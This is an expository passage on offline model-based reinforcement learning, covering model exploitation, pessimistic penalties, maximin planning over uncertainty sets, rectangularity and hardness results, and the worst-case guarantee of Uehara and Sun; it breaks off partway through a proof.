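# Worst-case planning from fixed data: uncertainty sets, maximin objectives and the difficulty of tuning their Lagrangian relaxations

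## Why can a policy trained on a learned model fail in the real environment?

In offline reinforcement learning, a program learns how to act from a fixed set of recorded experience, with no further interaction. Hospitals have years of treatment records and car makers have driving logs, but live experiments with a half-trained program cost money and can hurt people. The program can instead be trained in a simulator fitted to the records. But a simulator fitted to limited records is wrong in places, and training tends to steer the program into those places. Worst-case planning is one response. It chooses the behaviour that does best under the least favourable simulator that still fits the records.

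### States, actions and values

Reinforcement learning divides behaviour into steps. At each step, the environment is in a state $s$ (for a walking robot, its joint angles and speeds) and the agent takes an action $a$ (the torques at its joints). The agent then receives a reward $r$, a number that scores the step, and the environment moves to a next state $s'$. The record $(s, a, r, s')$ is called a transition. The transition distribution $T(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability of each next state, which depends only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state.

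The goal is a high sum of rewards over time. A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks the rewards that come later, so that a reward $t$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^t$ times its size. The value of a policy is the discounted sum it can expect:

$$V_T^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \;\Big|\; s_0 = s\Big].$$

$V_T^\pi$ without a state argument is the average value over starting states. The Q-function $Q_T^\pi(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy $\pi$ afterwards. The subscript matters because a policy's value in the real environment, $V_T^\pi$, can be quite different from its value in a learned model of that environment, $V_{\hat T}^\pi$.

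In the offline setting, the agent has only a dataset $D$ of transitions collected by one or more earlier policies. The policy it learns will usually visit states and take actions in different proportions from those in $D$. This mismatch is called distributional shift, and *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (He, 2023) describes it as the main problem facing every current offline model-based method.

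### Training inside a learned model

A dynamics model $\hat T(s', r \mid s, a)$ is a learned distribution over the next state and reward. The standard way to fit one is maximum likelihood: adjust the model's parameters until the recorded transitions are as probable as possible, which means minimising

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s') \sim D}\big[\log \hat T(s', r \mid s, a)\big].$$

The model is usually a neural network that outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian distribution, and researchers tend to train an ensemble of these networks, each from a different random initialization. The training loss covers only the state-action pairs in the dataset. The network still makes predictions for other pairs, but training never compares those predictions with data.

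A second stage then trains the policy inside the model. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the first stage maximises likelihood while the second maximises return. The model with the highest likelihood may therefore not be a good one for training a policy.

For the second stage many methods borrow a procedure called MBPO (model-based policy optimisation), which Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, introduced. It repeats four steps:

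1. Pick a recorded state at random.
2. Run the current policy in the model for $k$ steps from that state, and store the simulated transitions.
3. Update the critic, a network that estimates the Q-function, so that its estimate for each stored state and action moves toward the reward plus $\gamma$ times its own estimate for the next state.
4. Update the actor, the network that represents the policy, toward actions with high critic estimates.

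Offline versions mix simulated and recorded transitions. *RAMBO-RL* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022), which introduced the worst-case method RAMBO, takes half of each batch from recorded data and half from simulated data, and sets $k$ to 2 or 5.

The simulated runs are short because errors compound. A slightly wrong first prediction puts the model in a state a little unlike the recorded ones, where its second prediction is likely to be worse. Janner and colleagues bounded the gap between a policy's return in the model and its true return, and for full-length runs the bound grows with $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 10,000 at the common setting $\gamma = 0.99$. If runs start from recorded states and stop after $k$ steps, the bound's model-error term is proportional to $k/(1-\gamma)$. Their first bound for these short runs is still smallest at $k = 0$, which means not using the model. They justified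 a small positive $k$ by measuring model error as the policy changes and finding that it grows more slowly than the bound assumes.

MBPO was built for the online setting, where the agent keeps collecting real data. If the policy reaches a region where the model is too optimistic, the next batch of data can be used to correct the model. An offline agent collects no new data, so it can't correct these errors in the same way.

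### Why optimisation finds the errors

An identity that Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, adapted from earlier work makes the mechanism plain. For a real environment $T$ and a model $\hat T$ with the same reward function,

$$V_{\hat T}^\pi = V_T^\pi + \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t+1}\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi, \hat T}\big[G(s_t, a_t)\big],$$

$$G(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \hat T(s,a)}\big[V_T^\pi(s')\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T(s,a)}\big[V_T^\pi(s')\big].$$

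The quantity $G$ is positive wherever the model predicts a better next state than the real environment would deliver. Training can raise the left-hand side by finding a better policy, which raises the first term on the right, or by moving the policy to places where the model's errors favour it, which raises the second. These two kinds of improvement are indistinguishable using the model alone. The errors do not cancel out, because training moves the policy away from places where the model is too pessimistic and toward places where it is too optimistic. Using a model's errors to obtain returns that the real environment will not give is called model exploitation.

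Rigter and colleagues illustrate this failure with an example with one state dimension and one action dimension. Actions range from −1 to 1. The reward equals the current state, so larger states are better, and the next state depends only on the action. The dataset contains only actions between −0.3 and 0.3, and the best action in that range is 0.3. A maximum-likelihood model fits the data well within that range, but the fitted curve extrapolates upward outside it, so an action near 1 appears to lead to the best state. After 15 iterations of policy training in this model, the critic's values are far too high and the policy picks an action of about 1.

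The model was fitted correctly here, but the data are equally compatible with a curve that climbs beyond 0.3 and one that drops sharply, so maximum likelihood favors neither. The network still had to extrapolate, and the policy went where the extrapolated curve was highest.

### D4RL and the evidence from simulated robots

Measuring how much this matters on harder problems requires recorded data and an environment in which to score the result. *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) supplied both and became a standard benchmark for offline methods. In its most used tasks, three simulated robots, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, must learn to move forward. A dataset typically holds about a million steps. "Random" datasets come from an untrained policy and "medium" ones from a partly trained policy. "Medium-replay" contains everything recorded while training the medium policy, and "medium-expert"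 mixes expert data with weaker data in equal parts. In AntMaze, a harder family of tasks, a four-legged robot must cross a maze and is rewarded only at the goal.

The simulator serves only to grade the finished policy. Fu and colleagues chose simulation because judging a new policy from old logs alone was not reliable enough. Scores are rescaled returns,

$$100 \times \frac{\text{return} - \text{random return}}{\text{expert return} - \text{random return}},$$

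so a random policy gets 0 and an expert 100. *Minari* (2026), a paper on an open library of datasets, lists 31 from D4RL among its holdings. Some care is necessary with older numbers, since the later "v2" robot datasets contain better-performing data than the original "v0" ones.

On these robots, unprotected training in a learned model fails often, though not always. Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) tested it in *MOReL* on their own datasets for the same robots. The policy's real return first rose to a level comparable with established offline methods, but on all three robots it could then fall quickly after a few hundred more steps of policy improvement. This is what one would expect if the policy first learns real skills and then starts to exploit the model's errors. In the D4RL tests of Yu and colleagues, plain MBPO scored 9.7 on HalfCheetah medium-expert, where imitating the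 recorded actions scored 35.8. On HalfCheetah medium-replay, however, MBPO scored 47.3 and imitation 38.4. How well unprotected training works seems to depend heavily on how varied the data are.

### Pessimism and its two simplest forms

The common remedy is pessimism, which lowers the estimated value of whatever the data do not support. The policy then takes an untried action only if its estimated value is still the highest after this penalty. In the one-dimensional example, a large enough penalty on actions beyond 0.3 stops the policy from preferring 1.

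The most direct approach keeps the policy close to the data. BEAR (2019) restricts the policy to actions the data-collecting policy might have taken. BRAC, also from 2019, subtracts a penalty that grows with the statistical distance between the two policies. This works well when the data are narrow but decent. On Walker2d medium, for example, Yu and colleagues list a score of 81.3 for a BRAC variant and 17.8 for their own method, MOPO. But a policy tied to poor data stays poor, and Kidambi and colleagues call the restriction potentially overly conservative. Yu and colleagues tested this by taking recordings of HalfCheetah learning to run and changing the reward to favour jumping. The best recorded trajectory earned 1,809 under the new reward. The methods that stay close to the data earned at most 1,070, while plain MBPO earned 2,971 and MOPO earned 4,017.

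MOPO belongs to the second form, which lets the policy leave the data but charges it for uncertainty. The policy trains on the reward

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \beta\, u(s,a),$$

where $\hat r$ is the predicted reward, $u$ estimates how wrong the model is at that state and action, and $\beta$ (printed as λ in the paper) is the size of the charge. If $u$ never falls below the true model error and $\beta$ is large enough, the value under $\tilde r$ is a lower bound on the real value, and the learned policy is at least as good as any other policy minus $2\beta$ times the uncertainty that the other policy accumulates in the model. In practice nobody has such a $u$. MOPO uses the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicts, and Yu and colleagues say openly that this estimator has no theoretical guarantee. They set $\beta$ by hand, and note that it should be larger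 when $u$ understates the true error and smaller when $u$ overstates it. A fixed dataset gives little help in telling which is the case.

MOReL, from the same month, measures disagreement between the networks as the largest distance between any two of their predictions for the next state. If this exceeds a threshold, the simulated run ends in an absorbing state called HALT with a low reward. MOPO's penalty is gradual, so the policy can cross an uncertain region and come back, whereas MOReL ends the run there. MOPO beat plain MBPO on eleven of twelve D4RL robot datasets (the exception was Hopper medium-expert, where it scored 23.7 against MBPO's 56.0), and MOReL's learning curves stayed stable where those of the version without this cut-off collapsed. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends simulated runs in much the same way.

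### Can a network's uncertainty be trusted?

Both penalties depend on an accurate uncertainty estimate. The networks in an ensemble are trained on the same data and usually share an architecture, so they can make the same extrapolation errors. In the one-dimensional example, if every network continued the curve upward, their predictions for the action 1 would be similar and the disagreement penalty there would be small. Rigter and colleagues avoid uncertainty estimates altogether because they consider those from neural networks unreliable. Chen and colleagues add that ensemble penalties are heuristics, so algorithms that use them lack formal performance guarantees.

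It is less clear how bad the estimates are in practice. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2021) compared several penalties with the model's true error along simulated runs. The results varied a good deal between penalties, and some tracked the error surprisingly well. Rigter and colleagues cite this study for the claim that uncertainty estimates can be unreliable. The study supports that claim but does not show that the estimates must be unreliable. The strongest form of the objection is that someone with only a fixed dataset has a hard time finding out whether the chosen estimate is one of the good ones.

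A method can be pessimistic without explicitly estimating uncertainty. CQL, a 2020 method that uses no dynamics model, lowers the critic's values for actions that are more probable under the policy than in the data. *Incorporating Explicit Uncertainty Estimates into Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that this amounts to an implicit uncertainty, equal to the action's probability under the policy divided by its probability in the data, minus one. COMBO (2021) applies the same kind of penalty to simulated transitions. RAMBO instead trains the model to lower the policy's value while still fitting the data, and leaves the reward and the critic's update rule unchanged. In the one-dimensional example, the model then predicts low states for actions outside the recorded range, and after 15 iterations the policy settles on an action of about 0.3.

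## What does it mean to plan against the worst model the data allow?

RAMBO approximately solves a problem that Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, had stated a year earlier. Take every model of the environment that fits the recorded data well enough, find the one in which a given policy does worst, and score the policy by its value there. Then choose the policy with the highest score. This is the maximin objective:

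$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\hat T \in \mathcal{M}_D} V_{\hat T}^{\pi}.$$

$\mathcal{M}_D$ is the uncertainty set, which holds the models judged consistent with the dataset $D$.

Researchers usually describe this as a game. One player picks a policy to make the value high, and an adversary, who knows that policy, picks a model from the set to make the value low. The adversary is a way of computing how badly a policy might do under the models the data allow, and the real environment need not be hostile.

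### Building the uncertainty set

Uehara and Sun build the set in four steps:

1. Fix a class $\mathcal{M}$ of candidate models. In a small problem this can be every possible table of transition probabilities. With a neural network it is every setting of the weights.
2. Find the maximum-likelihood model $\hat T_{\text{MLE}}$ in that class.
3. At each recorded state-action pair, measure how far a candidate's prediction lies from that of $\hat T_{\text{MLE}}$. The measure is the total variation distance, $\mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \tfrac12 \sum_{s'} |p(s') - q(s')|$, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same outcome.
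4. Square these distances, average them over the dataset, and keep the candidates whose average is at most the radius $\xi$.

In one line,

$$\mathcal{M}_D = \Big\{ \hat T \in \mathcal{M} \;:\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\mathrm{TV}\big(\hat T_{\text{MLE}}(\cdot \mid s,a),\, \hat T(\cdot \mid s,a)\big)^2\big] \le \xi \Big\}.$$

The average is taken over the recorded pairs, so each pair is weighted by how often it occurs in the data, and a pair that never occurs has no weight. Rigter and colleagues, who use the same set but include the reward in the model, point out that the set does not restrict the model where there are no data. Uehara and Sun choose $\xi$ so that, with high probability, the set contains the real environment and the worst-case value is therefore a lower bound on the real one.

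### Three actions and one budget

A small example shows what the averaging does. There is one state and three actions, and each action either succeeds (reward 1) or fails (reward 0), after which the run ends. In the records, action A succeeded 60 times in 100 and action B 3 times in 3. Nobody ever tried action C. With only two outcomes, the total variation distance is just the difference between two success rates. With a radius of 0.01 the constraint reads

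$$\frac{100}{103}(p_A - 0.6)^2 + \frac{3}{103}(p_B - 1)^2 \le 0.01,$$

and C does not appear in it.

If the policy picks A, the adversary gains nothing by changing B, so it uses the whole budget on A and lowers the success rate by $\sqrt{0.01 \times 103/100} \approx 0.10$. If the policy picks B, the same budget lowers the success rate by $\sqrt{0.01 \times 103/3} \approx 0.59$, because B makes up so little of the data. If the policy picks C, the adversary can choose any success rate, so it chooses 0.

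| Action | Record | Estimated success rate | Worst case if the policy picks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 of 100 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| B | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| C | none | none | 0 |

A planner would choose B under the plain estimate but A under the worst case. Maximum likelihood gives no estimate for C, so a neural network's prediction for it would be pure extrapolation.

A policy that randomises between A and B has a better worst-case success rate than one that always picks the same action. If it picks A 82% of the time and B 18%, that rate is about 0.54, because the adversary has to split one budget between two actions.

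The same arithmetic is more worrying on a dataset of a million steps, where the states are continuous and almost every recorded pair occurs once. A radius of 0.01 then allows a model whose predictions are completely different at 10,000 of the recorded pairs and unchanged at the rest. The model class makes this difficult, because a neural network uses the same weights for all its predictions and can't easily change one without also changing those at nearby pairs.

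### Rectangular sets and the robust Bellman equation

Planning against a set of models is much older than offline reinforcement learning. In the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément (2026) traces it back to 1973. A Markov decision process describes a problem by its states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards, and the robust version replaces the single transition distribution with a set of them. Two papers from 2005, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui, set out the framework that later work builds on.

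That work relies heavily on a property called rectangularity. A set is rectangular by state-action pair if it has the form

$$\mathcal{P} = \prod_{(s,a)} \mathcal{P}_{s,a},$$

which means that the adversary chooses the next-state distribution for each pair from a separate menu $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$, and its choice at one pair has no effect on the menu at another. A typical menu holds every distribution within some distance of the estimate for that pair. The name comes from the two-dimensional case, in which a rectangle is the set of points whose coordinates each lie in their own interval.

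For such sets the worst case obeys a simple recursion, the robust Bellman equation:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}_{s,a}} \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim p}\Big[\max_{b} Q(s',b)\Big].$$

Without the minimum, this is the ordinary Bellman equation, which defines the best achievable value of an action through the values of the states that follow it. Dynamic programming means solving a problem through such a recursion. One starts from any guess for $Q$, applies the right-hand side to every state-action pair, and repeats. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so the guesses converge to the exact worst-case values. The best policy then takes the action with the highest $Q$ in each state, so randomising is unnecessary.

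A weaker form, rectangularity by state, gives the adversary one menu per state, from which it picks the distributions for all the actions together. The recursion becomes

$$V(s) = \max_{\pi(\cdot \mid s)} \; \min_{P_s \in \mathcal{P}_s} \; \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P_s(\cdot \mid a)}\big[r(s,a) + \gamma V(s')\big].$$

The example with A, B and C is of this kind, since it has one state and its actions share a budget. That is why mixing A and B helped.

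Grand-Clément explains that rectangularity makes the problem tractable because it lets the adversary choose independently in each state, just as an ordinary policy can. Finding the worst model for a fixed policy then becomes an ordinary decision problem, to which standard algorithms apply. The adversary's "action" in each state is a choice of transition distributions, and its reward is the negative of the agent's.

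### What a shared budget breaks

The data-averaged set of Uehara and Sun isn't rectangular in either sense, because all state-action pairs share one budget. To see the effect, now suppose half of all runs start in a state where only A is available and the other half start in a state where only B is.

A recursion that handles the two states separately finds a worst case of 0.50 in the first and 0.41 in the second, for an average of 0.46. But a model that combines both worst cases has an average squared distance of 0.02, twice the radius, so it isn't in the set. The worst model in the set leaves A at 0.58 and lowers B to 0.42, for an average of 0.50. If 99 runs in 100 began in A's state, the worst model would instead lower A to 0.50 and leave B at 0.97. The worst transitions in one state thus depend on how often the policy reaches the others, which a state-by-state recursion doesn't take into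 account.

The recursion's answer is still safe, but it is too pessimistic. *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (Li, Kuhn and Sutter, 2023) describes how, in general, value iteration on a non-rectangular set solves the problem for the smallest state-rectangular set that contains it. The resulting policy is over-conservative and may do poorly on new data.

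Coupling can also change which action is best. In an example from Grand-Clément, a single unknown number $p$ between 0 and 1 affects two states. In the first, the agent's best action has an expected reward of $1-p$. In the second, the agent chooses between a certain 0 and a gamble with an expected reward of $2p-1$. If every run starts in the second state, the worst case is $p=0$, where the gamble loses 1, so the agent should take the certain 0. If runs start in either state with equal probability, a low $p$ reduces the expected reward of the gamble but raises that of the first state. The best policy then gambles half the time, which guarantees an average reward of 1/4. The best choice in the second state therefore depends on whether the run could have started in the first, which no recursion on the value of the current state can represent.

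Grand-Clément shows that, for a closed and bounded uncertainty set, the robust recursion gives the right answer for every reward function, starting distribution and discount factor if and only if the set's convex hull (its members and all their weighted averages) is rectangular by state. If the hull is not rectangular, the recursion can still be right for a particular reward function, but this is not guaranteed.

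Memory can also help the agent, because the adversary commits to one model for the whole run and the agent may be able to learn which one it faces. Grand-Clément's example has two actions and two possible models. In one model, the first action leads to a state worth 1 and the second to a state worth nothing. In the other, the actions are swapped. Both states lead back to the start. The best policy without memory flips a coin each time and, at $\gamma = 0.99$, earns about 24.9. A policy that flips once, observes the result and then sticks with the right action earns about 49.3. The gain vanishes if the set also includes the models in between, since the adversary can then choose a model in which both actions succeed half the time. Uehara and Sun let policies use the whole history, whereas Rigter and colleagues consider only policies that use the current state alone.

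### How hard is the worst case to compute?

For general non-rectangular sets, even evaluating a single fixed policy is hard. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem proved in 2013 that deciding whether the policy's worst-case value passes a given threshold is strongly NP-hard when the set is a polyhedron, a shape with flat sides. No known algorithm solves all such problems in time polynomial in their size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. If the set is rectangular by state, a fixed policy can be evaluated in polynomial time for a wide range of shapes.

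Grand-Clément's proof shows where the difficulty comes from. It starts with a famous NP-hard problem, which is to decide whether a map of $n$ cities joined by one-way roads has a tour that visits every city exactly once and returns home. In the proof, the cities become states. The agent starts at home, has no choices to make, and receives 1 whenever it is there. The adversary tries to keep the agent away from home for as long as possible by setting the probability of taking each road out of each city, but the probabilities of the roads into each city must also add up to 1. This extra rule limits the average time between visits home to $n$ steps, and the adversary can push the value down to its theoretical minimum, $1/(1-\gamma^n)$, only if a full tour exists. A fast way to compute the worst case would therefore also solve the tour problem quickly. The rule about incoming roads makes the set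 non-rectangular because it ties together the choices made in different cities.

These proofs cover broad classes of sets and don't settle whether the data-averaged set above is hard. Some non-rectangular sets appear manageable. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) argues that the general hardness result does not apply to sets bounded by an $L_p$ norm, a family of distances that includes Euclidean distance, and proposes an efficient evaluation method for them. But there is no standard procedure. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) notes that several gradient algorithms for robust problems use the evaluation of a fixed policy as a subroutine. These algorithms therefore face the same difficulty. Rigter and colleagues turned to approximate adversarial training because they saw finding the worst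 model as the main obstacle to solving the maximin problem.

### Solving the rectangular case from recorded data

With a rectangular set, an agent can solve the problem from recorded data without searching for the worst model. Panaganti, Xu and colleagues (2022) do this in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data* with robust fitted Q-iteration (RFQI). They place a total variation ball of radius $\xi$ (ρ in the paper) around the true transition distribution $T(\cdot \mid s,a)$ at every state-action pair. The robust Bellman equation requires expectations under every distribution in that ball, but all the data come from $T$.

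A dual problem gets around this. In optimisation, a dual replaces a minimisation under constraints with a maximisation over a price or threshold, and under suitable conditions both have the same answer. Assume that rewards are never negative and that there is a fail state, which the agent can't leave and where it receives nothing. A fallen robot that is unable to get up is an example. The lowest possible value is then 0, and, writing $V(s') = \max_b Q(s',b)$,

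$$\min_{\mathrm{TV}(p,\,T) \le \xi} \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim p}[V(s')] \;=\; \max_{\eta \ge 0} \Big\{ (1-\xi)\,\eta - \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T}\big[(\eta - V(s'))_+\big] \Big\},$$

where $(x)_+$ means $x$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

The left side describes an adversary that takes a probability of $\xi$ away from the best next states and moves it to the fail state. On the right, $\eta$ marks the value above which next states lose their probability. We can check that the two sides agree for action A, where success is worth 1 and has probability 0.6, failure is worth 0, and $\xi = 0.1$. The right side equals $0.9\eta - 0.4\eta = 0.5\eta$ for $\eta$ up to 1 and falls after that, so its maximum is 0.5. The adversary achieves the same value by moving a probability of 0.1 from success to failure.

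The right side involves only an expectation under $T$, and recorded transitions can estimate that. Solving for a separate $\eta$ at every pair would take too long in a large problem, so RFQI learns a function $g(s,a)$ that outputs the threshold. It starts with $Q = 0$ and repeats two steps:

1. Fit $g$ by minimising the average over the dataset of $(g(s,a) - \max_b Q(s',b))_+ - (1-\xi)\,g(s,a)$.
2. Fit a new $Q$ by least squares to the targets $r + \gamma\big[(1-\xi)\,g(s,a) - (g(s,a) - \max_b Q(s',b))_+\big]$.

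After the last round, the policy takes the action with the highest $Q$. The algorithm trains neither a dynamics model nor an adversary.

Panaganti and colleagues tested RFQI on CartPole, where a cart must keep a pole upright, and on Hopper, changing the physics after training. On CartPole they altered the force that pushes the cart and added random disturbances to the actions, and on Hopper they varied the stiffness of the leg joint. Averaged over 20 training runs, RFQI lost less reward than non-robust methods as conditions moved away from those in the data. On CartPole it performed about as well as a robust method that can collect fresh data from several versions of the environment.

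RFQI's guarantee, however, assumes that the data cover the states and actions that any policy might visit. Action C violates this assumption because it never appears in the data. Neither fitting step has a term for C, so the values of $g$ and $Q$ for C are again extrapolated. RFQI protects against an environment that differs from the recorded one, but it does not solve the problem of missing data.

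### Estimation error and a changing environment

The maximin objective serves two purposes, and the formulas are almost the same for both. The first is to guard against estimation error. The records come from one fixed environment, and the agent will later act in that same environment. The uncertainty set represents what the records leave unknown, so it should shrink as they accumulate. For a finite class of models, Uehara and Sun make the set's radius proportional to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of recorded transitions.

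The second purpose is to guard against later changes in the environment. Friction, weight or terrain may be different when the robot is deployed, and the designer sizes the set according to how large a difference the robot should withstand, so more data don't shrink it. Suppose action A succeeded in exactly 60% of a billion trials. A planner guarding against estimation error would use a rate very close to 0.60, while one guarding against a shift of up to 0.1 would still use 0.50.

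Statistics can, at least in principle, supply the radius for estimation error. For a changed environment, somebody has to know what changes are likely, and Rigter and colleagues note that work on robust decision processes typically takes the set as given in advance. If both the estimate and the later environment may differ from the true distribution, the radii add. When the estimate at some pair lies within $\xi_1$ of the true distribution and the later environment lies within $\xi_2$ of the true distribution, the later environment lies within $\xi_1 + \xi_2$ of the estimate.

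The two purposes also require different experiments. D4RL evaluates a policy in the same simulator that produced the data, so a high score is evidence of protection against estimation error, but little evidence of how the policy would perform if the leg joint became stiffer. Panaganti and colleagues measured that, but with data they assume to be broad. RAMBO and its successors address estimation error, as does the rest of this account unless it mentions a change of environment.

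### What each distance permits

The choice of distance determines which models the adversary can use. Total variation measures how much probability moves, regardless of where it goes. If the allowed distance at a state-action pair is 0.1, the adversary can send a tenth of the transitions from that pair to the worst state in the problem, even if no robot could get there in one step. It can also use outcomes that never occurred in the data. Total variation also cannot exceed 1, and narrow distributions get close to that limit even when their centres are only slightly apart. For example, two normal distributions over a joint angle, each with a standard deviation of 0.01 and with centres 0.1 apart, have a total variation distance of almost exactly 1. The distance would hardly be larger if the centres were 10 apart.

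The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares probabilities by their ratio:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_{s'} p(s') \log \frac{p(s')}{q(s')}.$$

The KL divergence has no upper bound, and equals 50 for the two bell curves above. It is also asymmetric, and the order of the two models matters a great deal for planning. If $p$ is the adversary's model and $q$ the fitted one, the divergence is infinite whenever $p$ gives positive probability to an outcome that has zero probability under $q$. Action B never failed in its three trials, so its fitted failure rate is 0, and the adversary could not lower its success rate at all. If $p$ is instead the fitted model, the adversary must keep every observed outcome possible but can add new ones, which suits a small dataset much better. The inequality $\mathrm{TV}^2 \le \tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}$ holds in both orders, so a bound on the divergence always implies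 a bound on total variation.

As an alternative to their total variation set, Uehara and Sun offer a likelihood-ratio set, which contains every model whose average log-likelihood on the data is within a fixed amount of the best possible. If the model is a table of frequencies, this is the same as bounding the KL divergence from the fitted model to the candidate, averaged over the data. The likelihood-ratio constraint is usually easier to compute because it uses only the probabilities a model assigns to the recorded next states, whereas total variation compares two whole distributions at every state-action pair.

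Changing the distance can also change the decision. If we set the permitted drop in likelihood so that the worst case for A is again 0.50, the worst case for B rises from 0.41 to 0.50, and the two actions tie. If A's true success rate were 0.50, its record would be about one eighth as probable as under the best-fitting rate of 0.60. If B's true rate were 0.50, three successes in a row would have a probability of one eighth, against 1 under the best-fitting rate. A likelihood-ratio set therefore treats these two possibilities as equally plausible. The squared total variation constraint lets the adversary lower B's rate further, to 0.41, where three successes in a row have a probability of only 7%. Neither constraint restricts C's success rate.

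The Wasserstein distance multiplies the probability moved by the distance it travels. It equals 0.1 for the two bell curves and would be 10 if their centres were 10 apart. An adversary under this constraint can shift every prediction slightly, but moving probability to a remote state uses up the budget quickly. Small shifts are the kind of error one would expect from a model of a physical system. The constraint requires a meaningful distance between states, which is available for joint angles and speeds once someone has chosen their units, but not for camera images. ROMI (2026), a later revision of RAMBO, uses a Wasserstein set.

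### The least conservative set

Non-rectangular sets cause a lot of trouble, but they let a planner be less pessimistic at the same level of confidence. The worst corner of a rectangular set combines the worst plausible error at every state-action pair, and independent errors are rarely all that bad at once. Citing classical results on the precision of estimates, Li and colleagues explained in 2023 that, with a lot of data, the smallest set containing the true transition probabilities at a given level of confidence is an ellipsoid around the maximum-likelihood model, which is not rectangular. A smaller set gives the adversary a smaller range of models to choose from, so the worst case is less severe.

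Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2025), in *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning*, turn this idea into a precise claim of optimality. They consider problems with finitely many states and actions and judge a policy by its long-run average reward per step. The data are a single trajectory recorded under one fixed policy, which may be unknown. From it, they count how often each combination of state, action and next state occurs. The observed frequencies approach the true ones as the trajectory grows, and large deviations theory, a branch of probability theory, gives the exponential rate at which the chance of a misleading sample shrinks. The rate depends on the size of the discrepancy, measured by a version of KL divergence with the observed frequencies as the first argument. The uncertainty set contains every transition model whose frequencies under the recording policy lie within a radius $\xi$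 (again ρ in the paper) of the observed ones. The estimate for a new policy is its worst average reward over that set.

Disappointment here means that the real average reward turns out lower than the estimate. For a trajectory of $T$ steps and a set of radius $\xi$, its probability falls roughly like $e^{-\xi T}$. With a radius of 0.01 and 1,000 steps, that is about one in 22,000, ignoring factors that change more slowly than the exponential. An estimator could achieve this rate just by always predicting a terrible reward. The theorem shows that, in the long run, the worst case over this set is the least conservative of all estimators whose probability of disappointment falls at least this fast, so none of them predicts a higher reward.

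So "least conservative" is relative to a strong requirement. At a fixed radius, the estimate stays below the truth by some margin even with unlimited data, but the chance of disappointment becomes extremely small. Someone content with a constant 5% chance of disappointment could shrink the radius as the data grow, as Uehara and Sun do. The theorem gives the best shape for the set once the user has chosen $\xi$ by deciding how quickly the risk should fall.

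This shape makes the problem non-rectangular and, in general, NP-hard, so Li and colleagues combine two approximate methods. A randomised search looks for the worst model for the current policy, and a gradient method improves the policy against that model. If the search succeeds each time, the gradient method needs a number of rounds proportional to $1/\epsilon^4$ to come within $\epsilon$ of the optimum. The running time of the search grows exponentially with the number of states and actions. The search worked well in their experiments on standard test problems, but those are far smaller than the problem of controlling a simulated robot, whose states are continuous.

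## What does the worst-case policy guarantee, and how large must the set be?

Planning with the maximin objective requires choosing a radius for the uncertainty set. If the radius is too small, the set may exclude the real environment, and the worst-case value may then not be a lower bound on the real value. If it is too large, the set includes models so bad that even actions that are well covered by the data look poor. Uehara and Sun specify a radius and prove a bound on how much worse the resulting policy can be than any other policy.

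### The guarantee

The theorem starts from a finite class $\mathcal{M}$ of $|\mathcal{M}|$ candidate models, one of which is the real environment $T$. Researchers call this last assumption realizability. The dataset holds $n$ transitions, whose state-action pairs are independent draws from a distribution $\rho$, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The radius is

$$\xi = \frac{c_1 \ln(c_2|\mathcal{M}|/\delta)}{n},$$

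where $\delta$ is the probability of failure one is willing to accept. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the maximin policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

$$V_T^{\pi^\dagger} - V_T^{\hat\pi} \;\le\; \frac{c_3\sqrt{C(\pi^\dagger)}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln(c_2|\mathcal{M}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

for every comparison policy $\pi^\dagger$. The letters $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ stand for fixed constants whose values the theorem leaves open, and $C(\pi^\dagger)$ is the coverage coefficient, a number that says how well the data cover what $\pi^\dagger$ does.

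The bound holds for all comparison policies at once. If the data cover the best policy poorly, a slightly worse policy that they cover well may still give a useful bound. The comparison policy may also depend on the whole history. Uehara and Sun consider this worthwhile because the data may cover a good history-dependent policy even when they don't cover the optimal policy.

### How the proof works

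The proof has four steps.

1. The real environment is in the set. By a standard result on maximum likelihood, the squared total variation distance between $\hat T_{\text{MLE}}$ and $T$, averaged over $\rho$, is at most a constant times $\ln(|\mathcal{M}|/\delta)/n$. Bernstein's inequality, which limits how far a sample average strays from its expectation, carries this over to the recorded pairs. With a suitable $c_1$, the real environment therefore lies within the radius with high probability.
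2. Every other model in the set is close to the real environment. Both lie within the radius of $\hat T_{\text{MLE}}$, so the average squared distance between them on the data is at most $4\xi$. A second use of Bernstein's inequality shows that the average over $\rho$ is of the same order.
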